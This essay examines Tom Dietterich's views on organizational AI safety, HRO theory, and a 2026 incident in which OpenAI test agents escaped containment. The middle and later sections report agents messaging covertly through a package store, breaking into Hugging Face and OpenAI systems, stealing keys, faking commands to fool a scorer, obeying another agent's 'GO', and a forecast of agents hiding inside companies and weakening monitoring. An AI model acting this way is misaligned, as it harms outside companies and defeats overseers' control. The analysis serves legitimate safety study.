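The political scientist Scott Sagan put the theory to a harder test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near misses with American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls, even though no weapon had ever detonated by accident, a record that seemed to support HRO theory. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

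The alarm was a safety device, which illustrates one of Sagan's main points, that extra safeguards make a system more complex and create new ways for it to fail. He also argued that organizations learn poorly from near misses because their members have reasons to hide mistakes or blame somebody junior. The second point is the more serious problem for Dietterich's rule, because an inspector relies on the organization's own reports, and the organizations that most need inspection may report the least.

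The engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues criticized both sides in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They found Perrow too pessimistic, because engineers can often design dangerous interactions out of a system. Their main complaint is that HRO research confuses reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system of reliable components can still cause an accident. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs in 1999, its sensors probably produced a brief signal that the software, working as designed, treated as a landing, so it shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

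In a milder example, police officers in South Wales can photograph a person with a phone and search for a match. They did this to 257 adults and 14 children in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). Of those scanned, 24 percent were from ethnic minorities, who make up about 7 percent of the population and 11 percent of those arrested. This problem would remain even if every match were correct, because it concerns whom the officers decide to scan.

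Leveson and her colleagues also objected to a common definition of an HRO as an organization that could have failed catastrophically many thousands of times but did not. Almost any organization in a dangerous industry meets this definition, because one that failed often would soon have to close. The definition is therefore little help in deciding which organizations may use AI.

### Evidence from hospitals

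Hospitals offer better evidence on whether high-reliability practices work, because many adopted them deliberately after poor results. Genesis Health System, which has five hospitals in Iowa, reported that its rate of serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. It counted an event as serious if staff departed from the standard of care and the patient suffered more than minor temporary harm.

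The hospitals had no comparison group, and medicine was changing in other ways over those nine years, so the remarkable drop to zero may have had other causes. The hospitals' own staff reported the events and decided which ones counted. A hospital can also eliminate the errors it tracks and still make many others.

Veazie, Peterson and Bourne (2019) reviewed such programs for the US Department of Veterans Affairs in *Implementation of High Reliability Organization Principles*. Programs that combined several measures and ran for at least two years were associated with a better safety culture and fewer serious safety events. The reviewers rated the strength of this evidence as low because only one study had evaluated each program.

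The hospital results make it plausible that an ordinary organization can become more reliable, which the original case studies could not show. They also suggest that the change takes years. A police force or hospital that starts changing when the software arrives will be using it long before the new habits are established, so the strict version of the rule would require the organization to change first.

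### Organizations without fast feedback

High-reliability practices may not transfer to every organization. An aircraft carrier's crew launches and lands aircraft repeatedly and usually notices a mistake at once, but an AI laboratory may train a new kind of system only a few times, and a flaw may stay hidden until long after release. Checklists also work best for tasks that people already understand well. Even deferring to expertise could go wrong, because the person who knows most about building a system may not think most carefully about its dangers.

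This objection to the 2018 paper is weaker than it seems, because Dietterich was writing about organizations that use AI, and many of them repeat the same task and soon learn of their mistakes. For example, officers in Cardiff who stopped the wrong person usually found out within minutes.

But feedback in such organizations often covers only one kind of error. Nobody tells the police when a wanted man walks past the camera unrecognized. Davies and colleagues describe a small field trial in which the system showed the potential to recognize about 76 percent of the people on its list. The force needed a special test to learn this. A hospital may also never learn what happened to a patient its software wrongly classed as healthy. An organization without this feedback has to create it, for example by sending its own staff past the cameras. The distinction between developers and users is also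 less clear than it was in 2018, since companies such as OpenAI now run their own systems as agents.

### Safety as control

In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025), Dietterich placed the rule within Leveson's broader view that safety is a control problem. A thermostat keeps a room warm by measuring the temperature and correcting for disturbances such as an open window. Similarly, a safety controller must detect whatever makes a system more dangerous and compensate for it.

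The controller in Dietterich's talk includes the organizations that build, operate and maintain the system, along with government regulators and elected officials. The disturbances include unforeseen hazards and cuts to budgets and staff. He noted that systems tend to drift toward the edge of safety. For instance, a police force might replace the two operators in its van with one and see no immediate harm. The remaining operator would check each match less carefully, which would reduce the safety margin even though nobody had decided to take more risk.

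The controller cannot detect such a drift from serious accidents, because they are too rare. Dietterich's slides give one death in 100 million hours as an acceptable risk for a truck on a freeway. To show with 95 percent confidence that a truck meets this target, its operator would need about 300 million hours without a death, or some 34,000 years for a single truck. Dietterich therefore proposes counting anomalies and near misses, which are much more common. However, a low count may mean either that the system is safe or that nobody is reporting problems.

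He combined this with the resilience researcher David Woods's idea that a resilient system is "poised to adapt". Engineers who optimize a design for cost or weight make it robust to the hazards they know but leave it little capacity to adapt to new ones. Dietterich wants them to keep the whole design process, including the alternatives they rejected, ready to resume when a new hazard appears. In his April 2025 talk, he suggested that AI tools could help find the parts of a system that contributed to a problem and propose repairs, which might range from retraining one component to redesigning the whole system.

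This wider view answers Leveson's criticism fairly well, since it makes safety a property of the whole system and includes the designers and contractors whom the 2018 paper had largely left out. It also eases the problem of judging reliability in advance, because permission to use AI no longer has to depend on a single decision. A regulator could license a small deployment, monitor near misses and withdraw the license if they increase. Dietterich does not propose such a license, but it follows naturally from treating safety as control.

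Sagan's objection is harder to meet. Outside controllers have less reason to hide an organization's mistakes, and some have acted in South Wales. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that two South Wales Police pilots had not fully complied with privacy, data protection and equality law, according to Peskett. The *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* describes a later audit by the ICO, the UK's data regulator. But outsiders still depend heavily on what the organization records, and elected officials, who are supposed to correct for budget cuts, may cause them. The talks also add no evidence that HRO practices cause good safety records, so the problem of studying only successful organizations remains.

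Dietterich was least confident about general-purpose AI, such as chatbots and agents that people use for almost anything. Engineers usually first define the conditions in which a system will operate, then work through the hazards in each. In his slides, Dietterich notes that general-purpose AI has no such definition outside narrow applications, that the technology changes extremely often, and that its safety controller is "poorly-developed", both in the organizations that manage the systems and in regulation. He did not apply his own rule to general-purpose AI, but even the lenient version would keep these systems out of high-risk work wherever nobody can define the conditions of use or build a controller in time.

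## Where does Dietterich think AI risk comes from, and do the events of 2026 bear him out?

In April 2014, several years before he wrote about organizations, Dietterich's main short-term worry about AI was crime. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he thought people could build malware that mutates over time, or bots that spread false stories to move stock prices. He did not rule out a chain reaction in which machines keep making themselves more intelligent, but he saw no evidence that one was likely. Memory was one obstacle, since most intelligent systems of the time could not run indefinitely. CALO, a Pentagon-funded assistant program he had worked on, filled its disks in about a week.

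Dietterich listed the biggest risks from AI as bugs, cyberattacks and bad user interfaces, according to Oregon State University's *EECS's Tom Dietterich at the Forefront of AI Dialog* (2015). By early 2015 Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had all warned about superintelligent machines. When Musk gave $10 million for safety research, Dietterich welcomed the money but said that the biggest risk was that algorithms "may not always work", as Stauth reported in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (2015). He considered machines that become self-aware and try to exterminate people to be closer to science fiction.

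That October he and Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, published a longer list in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015). They named five classes of risk: bugs, cyberattacks, misread instructions, shared control between people and machines, and the effect of automation on jobs and wages. Their example of a misread instruction is a self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible, which then drives at 125 miles an hour. They thought many stories about out-of-control superintelligence were variations on this problem. Shared control had already contributed to airline accidents in which pilots took over from an autopilot without understanding the situation.

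The two men thought a runaway "intelligence explosion" conflicted with what computer scientists know about the limits of algorithms. They still asked their colleagues to study every way of losing control of AI, "even if we judge the risks to be very small". For example, an autonomous program in charge of large weapons or a major part of the financial markets could be especially dangerous without careful oversight, and it "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

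### Four steps to an intelligence explosion

Dietterich explained his doubts about the explosion in an essay for the website Edge. Some writers compare AI to nuclear material, which can start a chain reaction if enough of it is in one place. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, replied that this could not happen by accident, because a system would have to go through four steps again and again:

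1. It runs experiments on the world, since reasoning alone seldom produces new knowledge.
2. It discovers simplifying structures that make hard problems manageable.
3. It designs new computers and algorithms that exploit those structures.
4. It gives these new systems the autonomy and resources to repeat the process.

The second step is necessary because the computation needed to solve most interesting problems grows exponentially with their size. A program that tries every combination of 30 yes-or-no choices must check about a billion, and each additional choice doubles that number. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more choices in the same time. Faster hardware is not enough, so the system would have to keep finding shortcuts.

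Dietterich thought the first three steps posed no danger of a chain reaction and could bring great benefits. The fourth worried him because it lets the process continue without people. He expected nearly all the "offspring" to fail, as most new devices do at first, but could not rule out an explosion if there were enough attempts. He considered regulating the third step but thought the rules would be hard to enforce, so he focused on limiting the resources new systems receive in the fourth. He answered the objection that a devious system might talk people into giving it more by saying that "in practice it is easy to limit the resources" it may use, as engineers do every day when they test new devices.

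### Authority without supervision

When Neumann asked Dietterich in 2019 for his favorite AI film or book, he chose *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He thought its computer, HAL, was the most accurate picture of how AI could lead to disaster. He said HAL creatively achieves the objective its creators programmed and kills the crew as a side effect; it doesn't "go rogue". This is the same problem as with the car that drives to the airport too fast.

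He remained skeptical in 2023, when many leading researchers signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In a discussion that AIhub (2023) published that July, he called the talk of existential threats a distraction from more immediate ones. He worried most about attacks that deceive people. Criminals had used a synthetic voice to convince someone he knew that they had kidnapped her daughter, and it took her about an hour to find out the truth. Dietterich said he was "stunned" that he had not expected deepfakes, but he had warned about misinformation bots nine years earlier.

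Apart from crime, most of these dangers begin when people give authority to a system that they don't understand or supervise. The car, for example, can do no harm until somebody lets it drive. The organization that grants the authority is therefore the natural place to prevent the harm, so Dietterich could turn from software to organizations in 2018 without changing his view of the risk. His deployment rule and his later account of safety as control follow the same reasoning. But both work best when a system has only the authority that people give it, and in July 2026 a large group of AI agents took much more authority than people had given them.

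### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible, which the test's developers had not intended. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

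OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but they had access to an internal store of software packages and found that they could leave messages there. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety.

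The agents already had a way to work out the flags. They had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Wijk and colleagues found faked commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. In these, an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes the researchers found were small tests, and the agents' written reasoning showed that they were meant to fool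 the automated scorer, not people.

A few agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical". Another agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover an attack on Hugging Face. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent treated this as authorization. That agent made much the same mistake as the officer on the *Vincennes* who passed on his colleagues' reports without checking them.

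People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene. The dates below come from OpenAI and from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message in the package store | No known response |
| Late May | Reached the internet | One team noticed |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the store | Received an alert but let the test continue |
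| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store, which went down | Blocked a known security hole and rebuilt the store |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board | Had restarted the tests |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not know about the attack |
| 13–19 July | Broke into an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert on 19 July and began stopping the tests |

### "Rogue AI in some sense"

Dietterich discussed the break-in with four other researchers in a conversation that AIhub (2026) published in November. He said the agents "should be considered rogue AI in some sense", meaning that people may be unable to stop such software. Old computer viruses still run on hardware that nobody has retired. He thought AI systems could build programs that persist forever in the same way, and said that "in that sense, we will lose control of those things".

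An agent that depends on a language model run by a company is easier to stop, because the company can cut off its access. But the company must first be able to tell agents apart. Dietterich pointed out that today's agents have no identities and carry only API keys, which work like passwords and can be copied. He wants every agent to have a cryptographic identity.

He did not describe a design, but the usual method would be to give each agent a secret key for signing its requests. Other computers could check the signature against a public record, and the company could refuse requests from any agent that misbehaved. This might have helped Hugging Face, which went to the FBI without knowing who had attacked it. But the July agents used other people's Hugging Face credentials, and later stole the package store's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials. An agent's key would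 therefore have to be stored where no agent, including that one, could reach it. The method also fails if someone runs a copy of a model on their own computers, because no company can cut off its access.

Dietterich also blamed OpenAI, which he said lacked good monitoring and "certainly wasn't properly structured as an organization". He said decades of experience with safety-critical systems had shown that there is "no such thing as automation", because people always have to build an organization around the machine to monitor it and find its failure modes before they cause serious trouble.

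His confidence that people can keep control has fallen. In 2015 he thought a new system would be easy to limit, and he now expects some AI-built programs to escape for good. But he still doesn't attribute hostile aims to machines, and his remedy is still human supervision. His use of "rogue" in 2026 is compatible with his 2019 remark about HAL, because the earlier remark was about a machine's motives and the later one was about whether anyone can switch it off.

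### The case for an organizational failure

OpenAI's own account largely supports Dietterich, because news of the anomaly did not reach the people who needed it. In late May, one team saw agents using the message board and the internet, but the leaders who handled the 5 July outage did not know that the board existed or why it was important. OpenAI treated the outage as a security incident. Its staff blocked the security hole they knew about, removed exposed credentials and restarted the tests before they understood the wider failure to contain the agents.

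OpenAI also had monitors for agents' written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It estimates its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The admissions about missed warnings are credible because they embarrass the company. The estimate, however, favors OpenAI, which made it after learning what to look for. Wijk and colleagues did not check the estimate because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

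Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, also calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem (one that comes from the agents' aims). *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, agrees with Perrow that such accidents are inevitable. It adds that society may reasonably accept them and learn from them. The essay says Perrow did not consider this option, but he named accepting the risk as one of the choices.

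"Normal accident" is also a poor description of what happened, because people had time to step in. Almost eight weeks passed between the agents' first access to the internet and OpenAI's decision to stop the tests, although the last stage, from working credentials to running code on Hugging Face's servers, took only about a day and a half. High-reliability practices are meant for accidents like this one, with repeated warnings and time to act on them.

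### The objection from the agents' aims

Poor supervision doesn't explain why 700 agents would attack a company that had nothing to do with their tasks. Their motives as well as their abilities alarmed Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that she had expected to find a few agents stealing answers, but found agents that risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how to cheat. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

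Cotra expects that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring as the company handed them more of its work. This is a serious objection to Dietterich's view because the organization meant to supervise the agents would increasingly consist of agents. Her percentage is an impression, and her forecast depends on continued rapid progress, but each step she describes extends something the July agents did or tried to do.

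The incident also contradicts Dietterich's claim that limiting resources is easy, because it is hard to do when a system is good at breaking into computers. OpenAI tested its systems in a restricted environment, as he said engineers do every day, but the agents got out through previously unknown security flaws and didn't have to persuade anyone to help them. This doesn't make his whole essay wrong, because the agents did not design successors and so never reached the fourth step.

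The memory limits Dietterich mentioned in 2014 did not help either. When an agent's run ended, what the agent had learned remained on the message board, so other agents could continue its work.

The comparison with HAL fits only some of the agents' behavior. Agents that cheat for a higher score are pursuing their training objective, much as HAL pursued its mission, but an agent that gives up its own score to help others is doing something its developers never asked for. The agents were also fairly good at teamwork. They shared expertise, divided the work and used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop one another from interfering with shared equipment. These habits resemble those of a high-reliability organization, but here they helped the agents attack.

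The best reply to Cotra is that OpenAI helped create these aims and could have restrained them. The company found that complex cheating increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it. It suspects that the unauthorized messages came from training in which agents were meant to work together. When OpenAI later tested models on ExploitGym with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) attributes such incidents to a chain of causes, from training and design to the agent's circumstances. On this approach, bad aims and bad management can both cause the same accident, and an organization's responsibility for safety begins when it trains the system.

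This reply explains July well but is less reassuring about the future. Suppose one agent in ten would attack without the controls and one in 1,000 with them. Among 10,000 agents, ten would still attack. In July, it took only one agent to start the main message board. Monitoring would also have been unusually easy because the agents wrote down their plans and, as Cotra notes, were not trying very hard to hide from people. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, objects that OpenAI thinks the problem is "mostly prosaic". Dietterich is right that a better organization would probably have stopped this attack, but his November remarks don't explain how people could supervise agents that hide their reasoning.

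### Will consumers want agents?

Dietterich also predicted that "end consumers are not going to like agents very much", because they won't want the burden of monitoring them. He pointed out that software engineers who use AI to write programs now spend their time monitoring it, and that the robotaxi company Waymo had to hire human monitors.

Waymo is a weak example for this forecast because the company pays for the monitoring and passengers do none. A company that sells personal agents could do the same and include the cost in the price. Monitoring a car is simpler, though, since everyone agrees it should not hit anything, while only the customer knows whether an agent booked the right hotel.

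The number of sign-ups for agents is a poor test of the forecast because it doesn't show whether people like the agents, keep using them or trust them with anything important. Even frequent use could mean either that agents are easy to monitor or that people have stopped monitoring them. A better test would compare the time an agent saves its users with the time they spend checking its work, and record how often they catch a serious mistake. If millions of people happily use agents without checking them, Dietterich will have been wrong about what consumers like, but those people will be doing without the supervision he considers essential.
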